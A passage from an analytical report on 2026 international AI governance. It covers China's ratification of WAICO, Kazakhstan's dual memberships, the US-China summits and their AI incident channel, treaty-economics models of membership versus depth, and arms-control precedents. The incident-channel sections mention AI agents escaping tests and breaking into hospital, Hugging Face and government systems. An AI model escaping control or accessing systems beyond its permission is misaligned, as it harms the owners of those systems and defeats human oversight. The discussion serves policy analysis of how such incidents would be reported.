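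China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running, 第一财经 reports. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the news agency Tatar-inform. Acceptance can bind a state in the same way as ratification.

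WAICO rests on a treaty that members must ratify, which gives it a firmer legal form than the Hiroshima Process, NAAIMES or Pax Silica, none of which has such a treaty. A state that ratifies the treaty takes on membership and any dues and procedures that come with it, but no known duty to change how it develops or uses AI. No government is publicly known to have changed an AI policy because of WAICO, though it would be unfair to expect this before the Secretariat exists.

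Economic Daily defended the quick ratification by arguing that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries have too little say in it. WAICO does something to give those countries more say, but it may worsen the fragmentation, since a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta now has another set of meetings to attend and perhaps another set of standards to compare.

### Kazakhstan joins both

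Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the Washington summit of 25–26 June 2026 and is one of ten new partners that Tanner and colleagues name. *Kazakhstan Joins Global AI Partnership to Advance Trusted International Cooperation* (Raimbekova, 2026) reports that the country also joined the summit's statement on AI opportunity. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

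Kazakhstan was a willing signatory. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke at the conference the next day, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI. Ak Zhaiyk, a Kazakh newspaper, reports that he offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana. In the same speech, according to the newspaper Vremya, he regretted the world's fragmentation and the lack of trust between the major powers.

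Kazakhstan's decisions to join both Pax Silica and WAICO fit its long-standing policy of keeping good relations with several powers at once. It borders both China and Russia, and it exports minerals that Western manufacturers want. Pax Silica might bring investment and make U.S. officials more willing to listen to it on chips, while WAICO might bring training and Chinese technology. Neither required Kazakhstan to leave the other, and the Pax Silica declaration isn't binding, so Kazakhstan gave up very little by joining both.

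Other countries have similar overlaps and do not fit into a single bloc. Kenya signed the WAICO agreement and belongs to NAAIMES. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are members of the Global Partnership on AI, so companies based there may file reports under the Hiroshima Process.

The overlap does not extend to the stricter American arrangement, the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. None of its ten signatories is among WAICO's 37 countries, and Kazakhstan, a Pax Silica member, did not sign. One explanation is that governments can belong to both camps while membership carries few obligations, but have to choose once it involves controls. The evidence for this is thin, because the declaration is recent and creates few duties of its own, and because seven of its ten signatories were founders of Pax Silica.

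American chip rules could provide a better test. Suppose a data centre in Kazakhstan uses advanced American chips and wants to rent much of its capacity to a Chinese developer. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November, it may need a licence from Washington. If WAICO later encouraged members to share computing power, Kazakhstan might need American permission to share that data centre's capacity. It could keep both memberships and still have to choose between them when deciding how the data centre is used.

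Participants in the Brookings discussion worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would together encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two sides. That description is largely accurate for the United States and China, since neither belongs to the other's organisation, but it fits Kazakhstan and Kenya poorly. They have more to gain from two suppliers competing for their business than from either one winning, so they have a reason to keep both memberships as shallow as they are now.

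## Direct arrangements between the United States and China

The presidents of the United States and China met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. An arrangement between only these two countries would include the fewest members possible but cover about 90% of compute. So far, both governments have committed in writing to a channel for reporting AI incidents. The more ambitious promises come mostly from interviews with American officials.

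American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy already required this, so the statement probably changed little in Washington. But it was specific and appeared in both governments' published accounts of the meeting, so it is a useful standard for judging the promises of 2026.

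### Beijing in May

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) does not mention AI either, although it lists eight areas for closer exchanges, including tourism and public health.

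Four days after the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that he was confirming earlier remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Guo gave no date or agenda for the dialogue.

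Both governments acknowledged the dialogue only when officials spoke to reporters. The White House may have left it out of its fact sheet because the document was about jobs and exports, or the two sides may not have settled the wording in time. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* argues that competition over technology was among the most consequential issues between the two countries, even though neither government's published summary of the meeting mentioned it explicitly.

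Before the May summit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the leaders could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. The summit was still procedural by that standard, because the two governments agreed only to meet again.

In July, Reuters reported that officials planned to hold the talks in September, before Xi's trip to Washington. The talks would be the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China later called a session planned for November the "next exchange", which suggests that officials had already met.

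### Washington in September

Trump lowered expectations just before he received Xi on 24 September, posting that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that China felt the same. Bloomberg reported that he expected no moves towards guardrails at the summit, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

China's account of the talks gave a different impression. According to the Chinese readout, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had not published a readout by the next morning, so at first the only official record of Trump's private remarks on AI was China's.

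Both governments published lists of results on 26 September, Beijing time. The Chinese foreign ministry's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight items. Under that item, the two sides establish an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another session in November, and agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

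The White House also announced the channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House list also included an agreement between the leaders to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese list has no such item and uses "AI" throughout. The name matters little, but two months later the two governments' accounts differed in the same way on a much more serious subject.

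The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that this emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable. That stability had previously depended heavily on how well the two presidents got on.

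### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel lets one government tell another what has gone wrong before the other draws its own conclusions. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and started copying records from a hospital network in Chengdu, Chinese security staff would see an intrusion from American servers and could easily mistake it for espionage.

The company would first have to notice the problem and tell the US government. American officials would decide whether it qualified as an incident and send a message to a named office in Beijing. The message would give the time the intrusion began, the servers involved and the best way to block it, and would say that nobody had ordered the intrusion. The Chinese office would compare the message with the hospital's own records and reply with questions. China would learn how to stop the agent and would have a reason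 not to retaliate. The United States would learn how much damage the agent had done, which it could not see for itself.

China's published item does not define an incident, name an office on either side or list what a message must contain. It also sets no deadline for reporting or date for opening the channel. In the same week, Bengio had asked the Security Council for a shared definition of an incident.

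How useful the channel is will depend largely on which incidents must be reported. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked the platform Hugging Face. A rule that covered only damage in the other country might not have required the United States to notify China, while one that covered every serious loss of control would have required it to tell its main rival about a failure at a leading American company.

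The following invented cases show why a government might hesitate.

| Incident | Reason to send a message | Reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| A company's agent breaks into systems in the other country | The other side may otherwise suspect a deliberate attack | The sender admits fault and may face demands for compensation |
| Thieves copy the files of a frontier model | Both countries can watch for misuse | The other government may be behind the theft |
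| A faulty military drone crosses a border | The other side may hold its fire | The sender reveals a weakness in its weapons |
| Developers stop a dangerous agent before it escapes | Developers in both countries can avoid the same mistake | The rival learns what the model can do |

Governments have solved part of this problem before. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. An international convention of 1986, drawn up after the Chernobyl disaster, lists what a state must report about a nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours, including the accident's time, place and nature. AI incidents are harder to define than nuclear accidents. A detonation is obvious, but a company may need days to work out whether an AI agent,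 an employee or an outside hacker caused a breach.

Who receives a warning matters almost as much as what triggers it. A diplomat may be unable to interpret server logs, while a technical team that can interpret them may have no authority to delay a military response. Bessent spoke for the American side about the AI agreements in May and November, so the Treasury may have a large role, although it is not an obvious place to send a warning about a rogue agent. An accident involving a weapon might belong in the military channel instead, and officials could lose time deciding where to send the warning.

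Even a well-designed channel fails if one side refuses to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

The receiving government also has to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had ordered an attack could send the same apology as one whose company had made a mistake. Sharing records of the agent's actions or visibly shutting it down would help, but either could expose details the sender wants to keep secret. The two sides would find it easier to agree before an emergency on what evidence to exchange during one.

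The channel would have depth only if it carried news that the sender would otherwise have hidden.

### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit. Their meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not report that Trump agreed, nor does it mention the incident channel or the dialogue session due that month.

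Trump described an agreement to NBC, saying "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" but adding that "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A guardrail could therefore be anything from a ban on certain weapons to a promise to keep talking. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations to control AI and would not allow them.

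The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention this agreement.

Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, and perhaps software that chooses a supply route, but the second might cover neither, depending on what counts as major.

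"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi had used about nuclear weapons. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine-generated list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. An outside inspector would struggle to tell this officer from one who checks every target, because the weapon and the order to fire would look the same. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

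Of the main points from the three summits, only the incident channel has clear support in written lists from both governments.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI (May) | Bessent's remarks, but not the fact sheet | A spokesman's briefing, but not Wang Yi's |
| Incident channel (September) | White House list | Foreign ministry list |
| The name "super intelligence" (September) | White House list | Not in the foreign ministry list |
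| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump's interview with NBC | Not in the account of the meeting |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview with CNBC | Not in the account of the meeting |

China may well accept the last two points, which are close to what Xi said about human control. But if a Chinese commander gave an AI system more freedom than Bessent described, the United States would have no published Chinese promise to cite.

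### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The rule, which covers chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, took effect on the day the presidents met.

One reading is that rivals can limit a shared danger while still competing. Bessent took this view, telling CNBC that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. The Cold War offers some support for it, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships, while both kept building missiles. A government can want both chip controls, which are meant to slow a rival, and an incident channel, which deals with accidents that could hurt both countries.

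China's behaviour also fits this reading. Xi went ahead with the meeting and greeted Trump at the airport, which Ng reports Xi had never done for a foreign leader. The new limits were also not entirely unexpected, since Chinese commentators had predicted before the September summit that Washington would tighten its controls further, according to Asia Times (2026).

The other reading is that the two governments could combine guardrails with chip controls so easily because the guardrails require almost nothing of them. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports Trump saying he does not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies. If he still thinks so, the "minimum" may be whatever American companies already do. The chip controls could also make the incident channel harder to use. A Chinese official who believes Washington wants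 to hold back China's AI industry may fear that Washington will use an honest accident report to justify the next restriction.

The chip rule is weak evidence either way, because two rivals with a strict safety agreement might still refuse to sell each other chips. The lack of a shared text is stronger evidence, and it favours the second reading of the November guardrails. The September channel has a firmer basis and could still become useful if the two governments agree on how it works.

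They have an early opportunity to do so, since Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A written definition of the guardrails or named contacts for the channel would be real progress. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with an easier issue, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. This could eventually help with AI, but it could also keep AI low on the agenda.

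### What other countries gain and lose

Other countries would benefit from anything that made a war or a serious AI accident between the two powers less likely, and they would not have to give anything up. Japan and South Korea have an interest in whether Chinese and American forces let machines decide when to fire. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, would be in an easier position if the two powers were on better terms.

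But other countries have no say in what the two powers agree. Liu (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that the Beijing summit gave the rest of the world reason to worry that "strategic stability", the two governments' name for their new relationship, could become a bargain "over their heads". Liu adds that "strategic stability" might conceal the rivalry rather than restrain it.

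Taiwan has particular reason for concern, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and the two presidents discuss its future in the same meetings as AI. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi moved directly from AI to Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support "Taiwan independence". Nothing published shows that the leaders traded concessions on one subject for concessions on the other, but Taiwan's government did not attend and has to rely on what Washington tells it.

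Other countries may also miss information they need. A channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia about the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government database. If an agent spread through computers in 20 countries, the two powers could be exchanging technical details while the other 18 were still trying to identify the problem. The two powers could reduce this risk by passing on warnings with the sensitive details removed, but the Chinese list does not include this step.

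A bilateral deal also leaves out developers elsewhere. The understanding that Bessent described would not bind Russia, which has its own nuclear weapons and military AI, and an agreement on frontier models would not cover the French company Mistral AI. The two powers could invite other states to join later, but those states might reject terms they did not help write. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, then opened it to all countries. Most joined, but France and China, which were still developing their weapons, refused.

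Direct talks also partly conflict with what each government says elsewhere. The United States rejects global governance of AI but is willing to discuss the risks with China in two-party talks, where it can refuse any term and no majority can outvote it. China founded WAICO partly on the promise of an equal voice for every country, yet it agreed to an incident channel with only the United States.

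## How membership trades against depth

Many scholars think a large membership makes it harder for an agreement to achieve depth. They developed this idea mainly by studying pollution and trade agreements, and their models help to separate the AI problems that a small group could handle from those it could not. A small membership evidently doesn't guarantee depth, since the United States and China have agreed to very little about AI in writing, though the 87 states that endorsed the New Delhi declaration agreed to even less.

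### Starting with the willing

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, asked why so many international organisations begin with a few members and then expand. Part of their answer was that founders who want strict rules can agree on them before admitting states that are more reluctant. They argued that an organisation that admits everyone at the start tends to stay shallower.

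Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the argument with eleven states that pollute the same water. State 1 wants the strictest limit and state 11 the loosest. If a simple majority picks one limit for everyone, the member in the middle decides it. The limit is state 6's choice when all eleven belong, but state 3's when only the first five do.

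The order of joining can matter too. The same eleven states can end up with a much stricter limit if the five that want the strictest limits start alone. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assumed that decisions require two-thirds of the votes. If all eleven states start together with no limit and tighten it step by step, each step needs eight votes, so they stop at state 8's choice, beyond which only seven states want to go. If the first five start alone, each step needs only four votes, so they get as far as state 4's choice. They can then admit the other six and keep that limit, because loosening it would take eight votes and only seven states, 5 to 11, want to.

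The weakness of starting with a small group and a strict rule is that later states have to want to join. A government can refuse to sign a treaty, whereas the losers of a vote in a national parliament must still obey the law. Founders therefore need something to offer latecomers, and need to write the strict rule before they expand. Pax Silica instead grew from 7 signatories to 25 in eight months without a binding rule for newcomers to accept.

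### Different obligations for different members

Gilligan argues that the trade-off comes from requiring every member to follow the same rule. Suppose two committed states and one reluctant state share a lake. The reluctant state wants permission to pollute, but it gains nothing when the other two pollute more. So the committed states can keep strict limits for themselves and offer the reluctant one a looser limit, which is better for all three than no agreement.

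His model has five states that each prefer to pollute a certain amount but want the others to pollute nothing. States 1 to 4 would each emit 1 unit if left alone, and state 5 would emit 2. State 1 proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and every invited state must accept it.

| Emissions | All five in the treaty | State 5 left out |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 0.11 | 0.333 |
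| State 5 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total | 2.182 | 3.465 |

Leaving out state 5, the worst polluter, raises total emissions by more than half. States 2 to 4 also cut less without it. When state 5 joins, its cuts make the others better off, so state 1 can get them to accept deeper cuts in return.

State 5 would be better off outside the treaty, though, because it would benefit from the other states' cuts without making any itself. Gilligan rules this out in his model by assuming that the treaty fails if any state refuses to join, which he acknowledges is a limitation. In practice, treaties usually take effect without every relevant state.

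Some AI commitments could vary between members. States could accept different ceilings on computing power, just as countries accepted different emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Chip controls leave less room for variation, because a buyer refused by one supplier can go to another with looser rules. Shared tests also lose much of their value if each country runs its own version. The trade-off between membership and depth is therefore likely to be sharpest in chip controls and testing, two areas where allied governments have done much of their work.

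Research on actual agreements also suggests that the trade-off depends on their design. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) argues that depth has several dimensions, including how specific the obligations are, so measuring it on a single scale is probably misleading. *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* (Chacha and Nussipov) predicts a trade-off when a large group makes its first trade deal, because its members want different things, but not in follow-up deals.

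### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) centres on the temptation that Gilligan set aside. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so an agreement lasts only if each member prefers membership to leaving. Barrett found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource being protected.

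A paper from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through one of Barrett's models. Each country's payoff is

*ωQ* − ½*cq*²

where *Q* is the total pollution cut by all countries, *q* is the country's own cut, *ω* is the benefit to each country of one unit of cuts, and *c* sets how fast costs rise. A country acting alone cuts *ω*/*c*. Members of a coalition of *k* countries take account of the benefit to one another, so each cuts *k* times as much.

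A member that leaves returns to the small cut, and the remaining members also cut a little less because they have one fewer partner to benefit. The leaver loses benefits worth 2(*k* − 1) but saves costs worth ½(*k*² − 1), both in units of *ω*²/*c*. The saving is larger whenever *k* is more than 3, so a coalition of four or more is unstable.

The FAO's example has ten identical countries.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total |
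|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A member of a four-country coalition receives 5,600 but would receive 6,200 by leaving and becoming an outsider to a coalition of three. The coalition settles at three members and captures only about 12% of what full cooperation could add.

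The number three depends on the cost and benefit formulas. Other formulas produce anything from no members to full membership, but in the versions the FAO reports, a large group holds together only when full cooperation would add little. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, by contrast, finds that a small coalition can become large over time when members cooperate only partially. In its model, the choice is between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones.

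These results are less discouraging for a limit on frontier training than for a climate treaty, because the US and China hold about 90% of large-scale computing power. An agreement between them would be small enough to be stable in Barrett's model. But the model omits race dynamics. A country that quits a pollution treaty only saves money, whereas one that quits a limit on AI might also overtake its rival.

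### Making outsiders pay

A country free-rides when it enjoys the benefits of an agreement without sharing the costs. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a way to make free-riding less rewarding. Club members would keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, such as $25 a ton, and charge a flat tariff, perhaps 2%, on all imports from non-members.

The tariff deliberately covers all goods. A tax on only the carbon in imports would miss most emissions, because many of them come from activities such as power generation, whose output is rarely traded. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity. A tariff on all goods gives a government a reason to join, whatever it exports, and Nordhaus estimates that the United States would lose about $10 billion a year if it were the only country to stay out.

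Nordhaus tested climate clubs in a model of 15 regions and reported the results in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology). Without tariffs on non-members, the club always collapsed, even when it started with the rich countries that had taken on Kyoto targets. At a carbon price of $25, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the tariff had to be at least 5% to secure more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, hardly any region would cut emissions more than it would have alone, so tariffs widened membership only when the required carbon price was moderate.

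Nordhaus's tariff is a believable threat because the countries that impose it gain from it. Countries that impose a chip embargo lose sales, so each has a reason to let its own firms cheat. Nordhaus also wanted new trade law to forbid retaliation, but no such law would stop China from withholding rare earths. Even in the climate case, Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubted that governments would see strong trade restrictions as credible or legitimate, and preferred to split the problem into separate, linked agreements.

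Any country could escape Nordhaus's tariff by adopting the carbon price, whereas Washington has not named a safety standard that China could meet to have the chip controls lifted. The controls may slow Chinese developers down, but they give China no reason to adopt the allies' rules.

### Five states and one rule

The trade-off between membership and depth depends on the kind of harm, as a small example shows. Suppose five states are negotiating a safety rule for AI developers, with strictness measured from 0 to 10. The strictest rules they would accept are 8, 8, 7, 4 and 3. Every member can veto the rule, so a group adopts the lowest of its members' limits. A state outside the group has no rule.

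If harm is proportional to the amount of uncontrolled AI development, a rule that covers half of AI development does half as much good as the same rule applied everywhere. A rule's score is then its strictness multiplied by the share of development it covers. The three strictest states hold 75% of development, split equally for simplicity, and the other two hold 12.5% each.

| Members | Common rule | Share of activity | Score |
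|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest two | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Strictest three | 7 | 75% | 5.25 |
| Strictest four | 4 | 87.5% | 3.5 |
| All five | 3 | 100% | 3 |

The club of three states does best because the third state adds a lot of activity and lowers strictness by only one point, while the fourth adds little and lowers it by three.

The table ignores leakage, the part of a rule's effect that members lose because activity moves to outsiders. A developer might train its next model in a country without the rule, or customers might switch to a foreign model that skipped the tests. If a fraction *L* of the club's effect leaks away, it still beats the full group as long as

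5.25 × (1 − *L*) > 3

which holds until *L* reaches about 43%.

Leakage is hard to quantify for AI, and it probably differs between training and use. Moving the training of a frontier model abroad takes a large data centre and thousands of advanced chips, which club members may be able to withhold, but users can switch to a foreign model in minutes. Strict rules can also spread beyond the club, since a company that sells in several countries may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

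Gilligan's solution improves on both groups. If all five states join and each accepts the strictest rule it can tolerate, the score is about 6.6, and activity can't leak to non-members because there are none. But it is hard to persuade the strict states to accept tighter rules than their competitors.

### When one developer is enough

If a single uncontrolled developer anywhere could cause the whole harm, the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. The club of three now scores 0, because two states have no rule, and the full group scores 3. Letting each state choose its own level doesn't raise the score, because the least strict state keeps it at 3 however strict the others are.

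Many familiar AI harms are closer to the proportional case. If half the world's chatbots stopped flattering vulnerable users, fewer people would come to harm, even if the other half continued. The same is true of biased hiring software and much AI-assisted fraud. A group of allies can protect many people from these harms without waiting for China, although some fraudsters would switch to models from outside the group.

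A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is closer to the weakest-link case. If one developer released it for anyone to download, strict rules in other countries could not undo the release, and an outbreak would spread across borders. An AI agent that escaped human control and copied itself between countries would raise the same problem. The biological weapons ban that Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council would therefore need broad membership.

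Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. One unguarded model can give attackers a new ability, but defenders can limit the damage by repairing their systems. A club could find and fix weaknesses before outsiders learned to exploit them, but only while its models were better than theirs. Even then, it would do little for countries that cannot apply the repairs.

The weakest-link case also depends on who can cause the harm. If only the three strict states had developers able to build the dangerous model, their club would cover every relevant actor and score 7. Its score would drop to 0 once a developer in a fourth state caught up. A group made up only of American allies can't rely on this exception for long, if at all, because Chinese institutions produced about a third of the world's notable AI models in 2025, by the UN panel's count.

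### Export controls on the Soviet bloc

The case for starting small is stronger if clubs later open to the states they left out. The United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949 to keep military technology from communist countries, and it never opened to the states it left out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, COCOM had 17 members at the end: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

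COCOM had no treaty, but it was deep because its members accepted a real constraint on their companies' sales. It worked by consensus, so any member could block another's export of a controlled product. In practice, the United States was the most likely to do so.

COCOM could not admit its targets without losing its purpose, and it closed on 31 March 1994, after the Cold War had ended. Its members replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which China has never joined. According to the arrangement's own history, Russia and four Central European countries joined the talks to set it up in September 1995, and it had 33 founding members by July 1996.

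The new body had more members but required less of them. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by an American security organisation, describes it as a voluntary association with no formal way to enforce compliance. Members share control lists and exchange information, but each decides for itself what to export. This fits a trade-off between membership and depth, though the larger membership may not have caused the loss of depth. With the Soviet Union gone, even the original 17 members had less reason to accept one another's vetoes.

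### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group included both Cold War rivals from the start. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it had built with the help of Canadian and American supplies. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how the US secretary of state chose a small, quiet meeting of the main suppliers over a large public conference. The group's seven founders were Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union.

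France, an ally, was the obstacle to depth. Several founders wanted to sell nuclear technology only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. France refused; it had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and did not want to join what might look like a cartel against poorer countries. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reports that in September 1975 British officials believed four of the seven founders supported the condition and two more would follow if France did. Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed the condition in 1977, according to a British file summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023).

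The other founders could have gone ahead without France, but Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without it, and a French company could have sold to any buyer the rest turned away. Controlling the supply of nuclear technology is close to a weakest-link problem, so the group accepted weaker rules to keep France in.

After 1977 the full group did not meet for more than 13 years. Stewart shows how this made exports harder to control. As early as 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be buying inverters, electrical devices with ordinary industrial uses, to enrich uranium. The group had no controls on such products and no meetings at which to agree on any, so Britain had to approach other supplier governments one by one.

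The group met again in 1991, mainly because of the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. France had meanwhile changed its position and joined the NPT in 1992. That year the group made full-scope safeguards a condition for significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons, and adopted controls on products with both civilian and nuclear uses. It was also adding members, and had 29 by June 1993, according to NonPro Archive's *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023). The growth in membership did not prevent the group from adopting stricter rules once France, the main opponent, had changed its position.

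Unbound Medicine's *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* lists 48 current members, including Russia and China. The group has not admitted India or Pakistan, whose applications failed because neither country is a party to the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Membership has depended more on a country's ability to supply nuclear goods and its acceptance of the rules than on its alliances.

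The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the most encouraging precedent for including a rival early, but its founders had an easier task because their guidelines covered sales to countries without nuclear weapons and did not limit American or Soviet arsenals. The closest AI equivalent would be a US–China agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or third countries. A limit on the two powers' own frontier training would be much harder for them to accept.

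### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came closest to the path that supporters of small clubs hope for. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together used 82% of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it restricted. Every UN member has since joined.

The protocol penalised states that did not join. Its original Article 4, as published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. From 1993, developing countries with easier terms under the protocol could not export the chemicals to non-members. Members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing those products from non-members.

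According to Brack, who studied the protocol's trade rules, these measures were meant to encourage states to join and to discourage factories from moving to countries without limits (leakage). The negotiators later disagreed about which purpose had mattered more. A non-member that submitted data and met the limits was exempt from the trade restrictions, so the penalty depended on its behaviour. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) points to similar provisions in treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste.

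The membership also grew for reasons other than trade limits. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply, a concession of the kind Gilligan's model allows. China and India joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help pay for the change. Industry found substitutes more cheaply than many expected. If compliance had stayed expensive, the trade penalty might have failed, as it did in Nordhaus's model at $100 a ton.

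An AI club could copy the exemption for outsiders who comply, for instance by opening its markets to any developer, wherever based, that passed its safety tests. Enforcing this would be harder than it was for CFCs. A customs officer can have a drum of chemicals analysed, but nobody can tell from a model's answers whether its developer secured the weights or tested for dangerous abilities before release. The club would need access to the developer's records and staff, and a Chinese company could grant that only with its government's permission.

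## How a bloc changes the race with outsiders

An agreement among allies can change how states outside it behave. If allies withhold chips from China, Chinese developers may slow down, but Beijing may also decide it must not lose the race. Models of technology races, in which each side trades safety for speed, help show which effect is likely to be larger.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

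A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds another's safe victory. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins as long as the win is safe, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

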